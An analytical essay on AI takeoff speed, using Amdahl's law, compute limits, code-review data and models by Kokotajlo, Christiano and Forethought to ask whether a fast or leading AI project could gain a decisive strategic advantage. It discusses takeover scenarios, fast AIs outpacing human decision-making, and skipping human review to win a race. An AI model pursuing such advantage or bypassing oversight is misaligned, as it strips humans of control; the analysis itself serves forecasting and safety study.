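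The comparison exaggerates the handicap, however, because a firm that exists for only four days a year also loses 361 days of production and deliveries. Humans facing an AI at 100x get four days' worth of thinking for each year the AI gets, but their factories run all year. The handicap is therefore most serious where most of the work is deciding, as in a cyberattack or a fast-moving negotiation, and much smaller where both sides are waiting for the same shipment.

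### Thinking fast and moving fast

Critch asked his listeners to imagine "decisions and actions" at 10 million times human speed, and his readers objected most to the second word. An AI that takes control of a drone does not make it fly any faster. Redesigning the machine would help only so far, because the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

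Moving the same machine 100 times faster therefore takes at least 100², or 10,000, times the energy. A one-kilogram part moving at one metre a second has half a joule of kinetic energy, and at 100 metres a second it has 5,000 joules. The motor would also have to supply that energy in a hundredth of the time, which takes a million times the power.

Faster decisions can still make a slow machine more effective. Suppose a military drone spends ten seconds waiting for an operator's approval and another ten aiming. If an AI approves each shot instantly, the drone fires twice as often without moving any faster. Faster thinking can't raise that rate further, because aiming still takes ten seconds, and the drone must also refuel and go in for repairs.

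Talking is easier to scale up. An AI at 100x could hold about a hundred phone calls at once and give each one as much thought as a person would. It could also consider every sentence from several angles before saying it. One reader suggested that it could earn money online and hire people for physical work. A sceptic answered that those people would still think and work at human speed, and that a very large campaign would be hard to hide. Both points seem right, but an AI that can do without people, or a company that lets its AI decide without asking anyone, gains an advantage over competitors that wait for people.

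### A fast human or a different kind of mind

A film of slowed-down people encourages viewers to picture the AI as a fast person behind the camera. One reader thought this misleading because a sped-up human mind doesn't illustrate how an AI may divide up the world in ways foreign to people, or how its goals may go wrong as a result.

AISafety.info's *Will AI be able to think faster than humans?* partly answers the objection. It agrees that advanced AI probably won't resemble a sped-up brain, but uses such a brain as a lower bound. If a program could do everything a brain does, only much faster, then the limit on what AI can do is at least that high. This reasoning is sound as long as such an emulation is possible at the speed in question. It supports the article's further suggestion of systems that strategise at "millions of times human speed or more" only if hardware can run a whole mind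 that fast.

Critch prefers the speed argument because it assumes little about how an AI thinks. He thinks the popular comparison, in which AI will treat humans as humans treat gorillas or ants, requires more assumptions about the design of the mind. He is right that the claim that humans would be slow requires few such assumptions. But the claim that an AI would take people apart requires a further assumption about the AI's goals, which can't be inferred from its speed.

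### When both minds are fast

None of the three stories includes a second fast-thinking side. Bostrom's fast mind has only a slow friend. Critch says his argument applies equally to one central AI and to an economy of many, so he claims no special advantage for the first AI. Yudkowsky rules out a rival by having the hardware melt whenever people in his story try to build a really powerful AI. He says he needs this to keep humans "in the flesh" around for the plot.

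Suppose two minds, A and B, both run at 10,000x and watch the teacup together. Each sees the cup take 75 minutes to fall and the friend still almost frozen, but each sees the other think and talk at normal speed. If they play chess while they wait, neither gets more thinking time. If B started only when the cup hit the carpet, A would be 75 subjective minutes ahead, and that lead would not grow once B was running.

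If the two minds run at different speeds, the ratio between their speed factors determines how fast each appears to the other. To a mind at 10,000x, a mind at 100x looks as slow as a human looks to a mind at 100x. The speed differences available commercially today are much smaller. OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs a model at up to 14 times its standard speed. At 14x, Magyar's twelve seconds would seem to last less than three minutes, and people would appear to cross the platform at ten centimetres a second. The slower system would be at a real disadvantage, but it would not seem as motionless as a plant.

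Yudkowsky's story can be extended to include a second fast civilization. The critic who objected to the humans' resources also noted that a real AI would have many weaker predecessors and independent contemporaries, so people would probably be on their guard. Suppose the aliens start a second simulated Earth one alien second after the first, and both develop at the same rate. The first Earth is always about 1,900 years of thinking ahead. If each Earth orders its vials at the same stage of its history, the first Earth's parcel arrives one alien second before the other's. To win by more than that, the first Earth would have to use its 1,900 years to find a faster method than the mail or a way to stop the other parcel.

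## What cannot be sped up by thinking faster?

A mind that spends most of its time waiting for something slow gains little from thinking faster. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. Amdahl's law gives the size of the gain:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that faster thinking speeds up, measured by the time it takes at human speed, and s is the speed factor.

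Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, 90 spent thinking and ten waiting for experiments, so p is 0.9. A digital mind at 100x does the thinking in 0.9 days but still waits ten, so it finishes in 10.9 days, about 9.2 times as fast as people. At 10,000x the thinking takes 13 minutes and the project takes just over ten days, about ten times as fast as people, and no higher speed could bring it below ten days.

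| Share of the work that is thinking | Overall speedup at 10x | At 100x | At 10,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |

The effect is even larger between two AIs. Suppose a project would take a human 90 days of thinking and ten days of waiting. An AI that thinks at 10,000 times human speed would finish in about ten days, and a rival at 100 times human speed would finish in 10.9. The first AI thinks 100 times faster than its rival but progresses only about 9 per cent faster. If the slower thinker found a way to halve its waiting, it would finish first, in 5.9 days.

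The same limit applies to a head start. If p is 0.9, a six-month lead at 100x provides 50 subjective years but only as much progress as people would make in 4.6 years. At 10,000x, the same lead provides 5,000 subjective years but only five years' worth of progress.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of waiting, but much of the disagreement about fast AI is over whether a clever enough mind could avoid most of that waiting.

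### Training runs, laboratories and building sites

In AI development, the longest single wait is usually a training run, which can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). A mind running at 100 times human speed would experience three months as 25 years. An AI researcher that thinks faster does not make the next model train faster, because the length of a run depends on the training method and the number of chips.

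Experiments are shorter than final training runs, but there are many of them, and they use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. He estimates that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs.

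More compute would shorten these waits, but getting it takes even longer. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but somebody still has to manufacture it and build a data centre to put it in, which Chan and colleagues describe as years-long cycles. People can also block construction. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

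The speed of laboratory work depends on how fast cells grow and chemicals react. Human cells that divide once a day need ten days to multiply a thousandfold, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Chan and colleagues think that even AI systems well beyond human ability might not speed up technological development very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

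These delays can hold back protective technologies more than harmful ones. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, deliver and inject each dose of a vaccine.

A delay that both sides face doesn't shorten the leader's lead in calendar time. If a chip factory takes three years to build and the leader starts six months before the follower, the leader still gets its chips six months earlier. But the leader has to spend those three years without the new chips, and the follower is building its own factory for the last two and a half of them.

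### Ways to wait less

A fast mind can use the time it spends waiting for an experiment to prepare for the results. During a ten-day experiment, a mind running at 100 times human speed has almost three subjective years to work out what each possible result would mean. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) predicts that AI researchers would get much more out of each experiment this way. They could find design mistakes before starting, pick the most promising ideas, and stop a run as soon as the result was clear.

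AI researchers could also run smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson suggest that an AI might learn to extrapolate so well that it could often skip the large experiment. This is the most important of their replies and the least certain, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Nobody has shown to what extent better reasoning could predict such failures.

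Running experiments in parallel saves time only if the researcher can plan them in advance. Suppose an investigation takes ten experiments of one month each, every experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. Run one after another, they take ten months. To finish in one month, the researcher would have to run every experiment that might become relevant, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments. Good judgement can rule out many of these experiments beforehand, but the rest still need laboratories or chips.

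A simulation can replace a slow physical experiment only if we already know the rules that govern the result. Engineers know the mechanics of bridges well enough to test many designs on a computer. But a simulated drug trial can't reveal a side effect that nobody has built into the simulation. Most experiments in AI research are already computations, so simulating one with less compute usually just means running a smaller version.

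Training runs could become shorter too. Eth and Davidson suggest that if better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. It could also keep improving a model after its main training run. They therefore expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, though they admit that each of these methods might fail.

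Some work depends little on the physical world. A program can check a mathematical proof within seconds, and most software needs only a computer to test it. Thinking can make up a very large share of such work, but even short waits become long at extreme speeds. Some of the tests in Sumner's rewrite of Bun took over a minute, which would feel like about a week to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human.

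### Can more thinking make up for less compute?

AI research falls between these cases because it is done on computers but needs a great many of them. If AI supplied 100 times as much thinking and the number of chips stayed the same, would research go 100 times faster, ten times faster or hardly faster at all?

Economists would say that the benefit of faster thinking depends on whether thinking and compute are substitutes or complements. Taxi drivers and taxis are complements, because a firm with 100 taxis gains almost nothing from hiring a thousand more drivers. Oil and gas are closer to substitutes for a power company that can burn either. In AI research, thinking substitutes for compute if a cleverer researcher can learn from one experiment what others learn from ten, but the two are complements if every idea eventually needs a large experiment to test it.

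The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thinking can replace compute in research. The two are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how much research speeds up when thinking increases and compute stays fixed, using the standard formula with equal weight on each input.

| | 30 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
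| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| In between (σ = 1) | 5.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 10 | 30 | 2,550 |

The first row is Amdahl's law with p at 0.5, so the law is a special case of the economists' formula. People who expect fast AI to get around the compute limit are in effect denying that the law applies to AI research. Which row applies matters a great deal between rivals. An AI at 10,000x progresses barely faster than one at 100x in the first row, ten times as fast in the second, and 84 times as fast in the third.

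Forethought, a research organisation, uses the middle row. In its simple model of AI research, thinking 30 times faster speeds up research by a factor of 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because parallel workers get in one another's way, so the two together make research about 15 times faster. After allowing for other methods and its own uncertainty, Forethought estimates that software progress would initially speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, once AI can do all AI research.

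This estimate relies on opinion as well as theory. Forethought cites a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of how much AI progress would speed up ranged from 2 to 20 times. In another set of interviews, researchers thought they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which suggests they could do a lot with less. But none of them has worked with anything like 900 times the present amount of thinking, and if hundreds of times as many digital researchers shared the same chips, each would have much less than a tenth of the compute that a researcher has now.

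Forethought and Chan et al. also argue that if AI companies had far fewer researchers, or much slower ones, progress would presumably slow dramatically, so more and faster researchers might speed it up dramatically. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because we would expect the same slowdown if thinking and compute were complements. In the first row of the table, cutting thinking to a hundredth makes research 50 times slower, but multiplying it by 100 only doubles the pace.

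*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure σ, and it produced two opposite estimates. It uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to a price change by shifting heavily from staff to compute, the two are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to reach one estimate of σ, 2.58.

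They then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. As the largest models grew, each such experiment became more expensive, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra large experiments.

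Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of full-size experiments every year, and the second estimate depends on that number. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. Both have since joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive and propose an experiment in which AI companies would give teams random amounts of labour and compute.

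Evidence on how algorithms improve gives sceptics a better argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that recent algorithms have raised training efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, which they express as a formula, better algorithms would help only up to the amount of compute available:

capability = min(algorithm quality, compute) × compute

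Suppose that with 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the real relationship is anything like this, an AI that thought for centuries about better algorithms would eventually stop becoming more capable until it got more chips.

Researchers may have looked mainly for methods that suit very large models because they expected to have more compute each year. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would instead look for methods that suit that supply. Eth and Davidson point to work on prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model, most of which needs little compute. They still lower their estimate of the returns to research because past progress took place while compute was growing rapidly.

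Limited compute would probably slow AI researchers down considerably, but nobody knows whether it would stop them. If 9 per cent of the work can't be sped up, which is compatible with the data, Amdahl's law gives a rival that thinks 100 times faster about a tenfold advantage.

### Code review at a software company

There is better evidence on delays from waiting for people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an anonymous software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

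Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. Developers started using AI in different months, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting and allowed for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46.

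Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The company moved much of its code review to AI, which kept output rising when human reviewers seemed likely to become the limit. Its developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less and more often simply approved.

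The company thus reduced the share of the work that had to wait for people, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Quality did not obviously fall, since developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. But the share of changes undone doesn't reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet, or whether people still understand the code.

The evidence from public AI code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific people may therefore account for much of the gap.

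In a race, human review puts careful projects at a disadvantage. As AI gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time, so a project gains more by skipping it.

### How much faster AI research is going

Figures from AI companies show much larger changes, but they are self-reported and mostly describe how much work AI does. Anthropic's AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues cite both figures.

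Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code had taken half of their working time and became eight times faster, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of only about 1.8 times. The increase in lines may also overstate the increase in useful code.

In a company survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. METR, which evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham and a co-author, surveyed technical workers and got estimates of between 1.4 and 2 times, which were also self-reported.

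Cunningham and colleagues asked whether gains of this size could keep AI progress accelerating without any more people or compute. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second number must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that an AI that scores one point higher must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

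Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point has added about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure instead of the threefold one lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, which Anthropic's 9 per cent would exceed. The upper figure from METR's survey works out at about 4 per cent per point, which is below both thresholds. On balance, the evidence so far is against self-sustaining acceleration, but not by a wide margin. Anthropic's 9 per cent is also an average over more than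 a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think newer systems contribute more, as do Chan and colleagues.

Some research tasks still need people. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways better AI can help, by doing more research with the same compute or by taking over tasks that only people could do before. The model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, but Amdahl's law shows how the two differ. If AI does 90 per cent of the work and people do the rest at their usual pace, research can go at most ten times faster, however fast the AI thinks. An AI that could take over nine-tenths of the remaining work would raise that limit to 100 times.

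## Does a head start grow or shrink when progress accelerates?

Suppose two AI projects follow exactly the same path and the second is six months behind. Both wait equally long for training runs and chips, so neither gains on the other through these delays. Whether the leader's advantage grows as progress accelerates depends on how we measure it.

Let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t, with time in years. The follower has the capability that the leader had half a year earlier, C(t − 0.5), so:

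clock-time lead = 0.5 years

capability lead = C(t) ÷ C(t − 0.5)

If the leader stays half a year ahead in clock time, as we assume here, its lead in capability depends on the shape of the growth curve. Capability here means any quantity that can double, such as how much research a system does in a day.

### Steady growth, accelerating growth and growth with a ceiling

If capability doubles every three months, a leader with a six-month head start is always two doublings ahead, and so four times as capable as the follower. The absolute difference still grows. If the leader is at 4 and the follower at 1, the difference is 3. A year later, the leader is at 64 and the follower at 16, and the difference is 48.

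Money invested at a fixed return grows exponentially, and if two investors earn the same return, the ratio between their investments stays the same. Grace asked her reading group why anyone should expect an intelligence explosion when investment produces only steady growth. One reader replied that improving one's own mind would be a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth looks steady to us but would have looked explosive to people who lived before it.

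Growth accelerates if a more capable system also improves at a higher percentage rate. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to capability, which gives:

C(t) = 1 ÷ (T − t)

T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For a follower half a year behind:

capability lead = (T − t + 0.5) ÷ (T − t)

| Time left before T | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability lead |
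|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 years | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 10 | 1.7 | 6 times |
| 0.01 years (under 4 days) | 100 | 2.0 | 51 times |

In the 33 days between the last two rows, the leader becomes ten times as capable, while the follower improves by less than a fifth.

No real system becomes infinitely capable, so growth of this kind has to slow eventually. The next table shows growth that begins by doubling every three months and slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000.

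| Time | Leader | Follower | Difference | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year before the peak | 111 | 30 | 81 | 3.7 times |
| 6 months before | 333 | 111 | 222 | 3 times |
| Peak difference | 667 | 333 | 333 | 2 times |
| 6 months after | 889 | 667 | 222 | 1.3 times |
| 1 year after | 970 | 889 | 81 | 1.1 times |

A takeoff might go through all three shapes, with steady growth at first, then acceleration, then a slowdown near some limit. The capability lead would grow, peak and then shrink. In every case, the follower reaches each level six months after the leader. If the leader spends those months only on improving itself, it may eventually have no advantage left, so the value of its head start depends mostly on whether it uses the time to do something the follower cannot undo.

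The projects may also be on different growth paths. If the leader doubles its capability every two months and the follower every three, the capability lead quadruples each year and the clock-time lead grows as well. This could happen if the leader had found a much better basic design. Grace quotes Robin Hanson, who in nine years as an AI researcher never saw the choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. His experience predates the methods behind current AI, so it is only weak evidence about what the next design could do.

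### When the second takeoff starts before the first has finished

Two takeoffs can overlap and still end with the follower far behind, as Bostrom pointed out in chapter 5 of his 2014 book. The formula for accelerating growth shows how. Suppose the leader's takeoff begins half a year before T and the follower's begins one month after the leader's. When the leader is one day from T, it has a capability of 365 and the follower has about 12, so the leader is roughly 31 times as capable. By then the leader has improved about 180-fold in six months, and the follower has improved about sixfold in five.

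The example depends on strong acceleration. Bostrom had a reason to expect it, which he expressed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, another part of Grace's reading guide, explains that the AI itself supplies much of the optimization power after a point Bostrom calls the crossover. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The guide calls this argument one of the most controversial in the book, and Grace does not think it holds.

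The crossover also makes rivals less dependent on shared outside research, because each then relies mainly on its own AI. The first project to cross gets this benefit while its rival is still waiting for outside researchers to make progress.

### One project against the rest of the world

Paul Christiano expects larger groups to overtake a project that is far ahead of its nearest rival, because such a project can still be tiny compared with the world. In a guest note for Grace's reading group, he wrote that a small group will also tend to sell or lease its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. Grace gives the example of writing. She suggests that its inventor could reasonably have expected it to speed up self-improvement enormously, but probably should not have hoarded it to try to seize power.

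The 10,000-fold rise in productivity that Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need works out as follows:

$1 billion × 10,000 = $10 trillion

Even this jump would bring the team to only $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the roughly $80 trillion the world produced at the time. Christiano thought a jump that large was conceivable but unlikely. A project that already spent $100 billion a year, however, could reach the same $10 trillion with a hundredfold increase.

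One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies, or steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also expected AI to be better suited to production than to war, so a very rich AI company might be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's. But he acknowledged that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent without becoming more productive.

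### How hoarding changes the sum

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave a different answer in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argued that a leader does not have to find more ideas than everyone else combined if it can use their ideas and keep its own secret.

Suppose ten projects each find ten ideas a year. Nine publish everything and the tenth publishes nothing. After a year, each of the nine can use 90 ideas, while the tenth can use all 100, even though it found only ten of them. If projects with more ideas also find new ones faster, the tenth project's lead in ideas will keep growing.

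Kokotajlo wanted to show that this could happen even in a gradual, or "soft", takeoff, so he accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He then argued in three steps.

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, he thought that the Germany of 1939 would probably have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910.
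2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be enough.
3. Leads of about that length are normal in technology, and an AI project could keep one by hoarding.

He concluded that there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The third step requires the hoarder to keep its secrets and to survive without selling its best technology. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. He also noted that DeepMind was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, so wealthy backers will sometimes wait a long time for profits. But Christiano's point about selling applies here, because a hoarder gives up income that its rivals can spend on research.

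The 30-year figure is also doubtful. It is based on great powers, which already had a large share of the world's wealth and soldiers, and a small company would presumably need a longer lead. Kokotajlo said he was no historian. His illustrative scenario also contains an arithmetic mistake. The leading project starts a year ahead, its lead narrows to six months, and he compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

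### Two cars and a strong wind

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He still thought that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. But he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time when he assumed that a project with such a lead had a reasonable chance of keeping it through several years of acceleration.

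Suppose the leader has 30 hoarded ideas. How far ahead it is in time depends on how fast the follower finds ideas:

30 ideas ÷ 10 ideas a year = 3 years

30 ideas ÷ 100 ideas a year = 0.3 years

If everyone speeds up tenfold, the leader's three-year head start shrinks to less than four months, even though it has lost none of its ideas. To stay three years ahead, it would need a lead worth 30 years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

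He illustrates the mistake with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. If both gain three metres per second every second, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later, but its lead in time is still three seconds. The gap between two projects that keep all their ideas secret behaves the same way.

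Now suppose that 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that blows equally on both cars. The wind represents published ideas, which reach everyone at the same time. The second car no longer has to repeat the first car's journey, because the wind pushes it along wherever it is on the road. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but at their new speed the second car covers it in much less than three seconds.

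The same thing happens with ideas. Suppose the leader starts 30 ideas ahead. Both projects receive 90 published ideas a year, and the leader finds ten more of its own while the follower finds nine. After three years the leader is 33 ideas ahead, but the follower gains 99 ideas a year, so it is only four months behind.

How much a lead shrinks therefore depends heavily on how much of the acceleration comes from outside progress that speeds up every project. Before Bostrom's crossover, the point at which a project starts to drive most of its own improvement, a leader may lose most of its clock-time lead simply because everybody is speeding up. After the crossover, the lead should shrink much less.

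Kokotajlo noted that the leader could attract more talent and investment because people know it is ahead, gather more data from its users, or lobby for rules that hold back competitors. One reader added that hoarding gets easier if research speeds up and spying does not. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He still predicted that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

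Another reader thought the original claim still held and the correction changed only the timing. Kokotajlo replied that a decisive advantage was still possible in a gradual takeoff, but that his argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because progress erodes a lead more when it is spread more widely.

### Years ahead or ideas ahead

The shrinking hurts the leader only if its power depends on how far ahead it is in time. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether power might depend on the lead in ideas instead. He replied "Maybe", called his model "a bit janky", and expected that someone could build a better one based on ideas.

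His numbers already support this. At 10 ideas a year, the 30-year lead he thought sufficient for conquest amounts to 300 ideas. He requires three years when progress is ten times faster and 0.3 years when it is 100 times faster, and both leads still amount to 300 ideas. A project with 30 hoarded ideas therefore has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the acceleration. The acceleration leaves the project equally far from the threshold, although Kokotajlo first believed it would carry the project over.

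The leader still has to hoard another 270 ideas, and faster progress lets it do so sooner. The table shows how long this takes if the leader hoards a fixed share of all new ideas and the follower hoards none.

| Leader's share of new ideas | World finds 10 ideas a year | 100 a year | 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,700 years | 270 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 270 years | 27 years | 2.7 years |
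| 30% | 90 years | 9 years | 11 months |

In his review, Kokotajlo guessed that a corporation with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. By this calculation, he is right if progress becomes 100 times faster, but if it becomes ten times faster, the takeoff would probably end before the corporation gained that advantage. Christiano had accepted a related point about major world powers, which do a far larger share of research than any company.

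The number of extra ideas may also be the wrong measure. If a rival has 1,000 ideas and the leader has 300 more, the leader has a 30 per cent advantage. Once shared progress brings the rival to 30,000, the same 300 ideas are an advantage of only one per cent. If power depends on proportions, shared progress does weaken the leader. Kokotajlo thought historical data could test his assumption by showing whether the lead a conqueror needed had shrunk as fast as the rate of new ideas had grown, but he did not have such data.

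Ideas also differ in their uses. One reader suggested that progress in each field comes in bursts, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A project could then be ordinary in most fields but overwhelmingly ahead in an important one. Thirty ideas about breaking into computers might give it more power than 300 ideas spread across all of science.

The clock-time lead still matters for anything that takes a fixed number of months. Suppose the leader invents a new weapon and needs six months to manufacture it in quantity. With a three-year lead, it has the weapon ready two and a half years before the follower has the design. With a lead of 0.3 years (about four months), the follower has the design before the leader has finished manufacturing. A leader with a large capability lead but a short clock-time lead can exploit its capability lead only by acting quickly, for instance through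 software.

### Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI progress becomes. Forethought estimated this with a model in which AI takes over all AI research and improves its own software while compute stays fixed. The estimate depends mostly on three parameters.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
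| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The second parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Forethought counts as one doubling any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Because the software does the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. The time needed for each doubling follows from the time needed for the last:

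next doubling time = last doubling time × 2<sup>p × (1/r − 1)</sup>

Here p describes how much additional parallel work speeds up research, and its median is 0.3. Each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 12 per cent less if r is 2.5. In the curve 1 ÷ (T − t), each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Forethought's median case therefore resembles a jump to a higher speed followed by nearly steady growth.

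The acceleration also ends well before software reaches its limits. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches those limits, so if r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance. Progress then slows, and the gap between leader and follower eventually begins to shrink.

Forethought derived its value of 1.2 for r from an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. It raised this figure to about 4 to include gains in capability and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowered the figure to 1.2, mostly because compute would stop growing and discoveries would become harder. One of the upward adjustments doubled the estimate because Forethought judged a more capable system to be worth more than extra copies of the old one. Without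 that adjustment, r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and got the following results.

| Progress at the recent pace | Squeezed into one year or less | Squeezed into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought warns against trusting the model's exact numbers, because all the parameters involved guesswork, especially the distance to the limits. The chance of ten years' progress in one rose to about 30 per cent in a version where AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over. The model leaves out any pause to check that new systems are safe. Forethought also mentions that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an intelligence explosion would improve algorithms by more than about tenfold. Bostrom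 thought a transition to superintelligence within days or weeks was plausible, which is much faster than most of Forethought's results.

To apply the results to a race, we can convert the leader's clock-time lead into progress at the old pace:

0.5 years × 10 years of progress a year = 5 years of progress

Forethought estimates that the effective compute used in AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the same lead can also be expressed in terms of effective compute.

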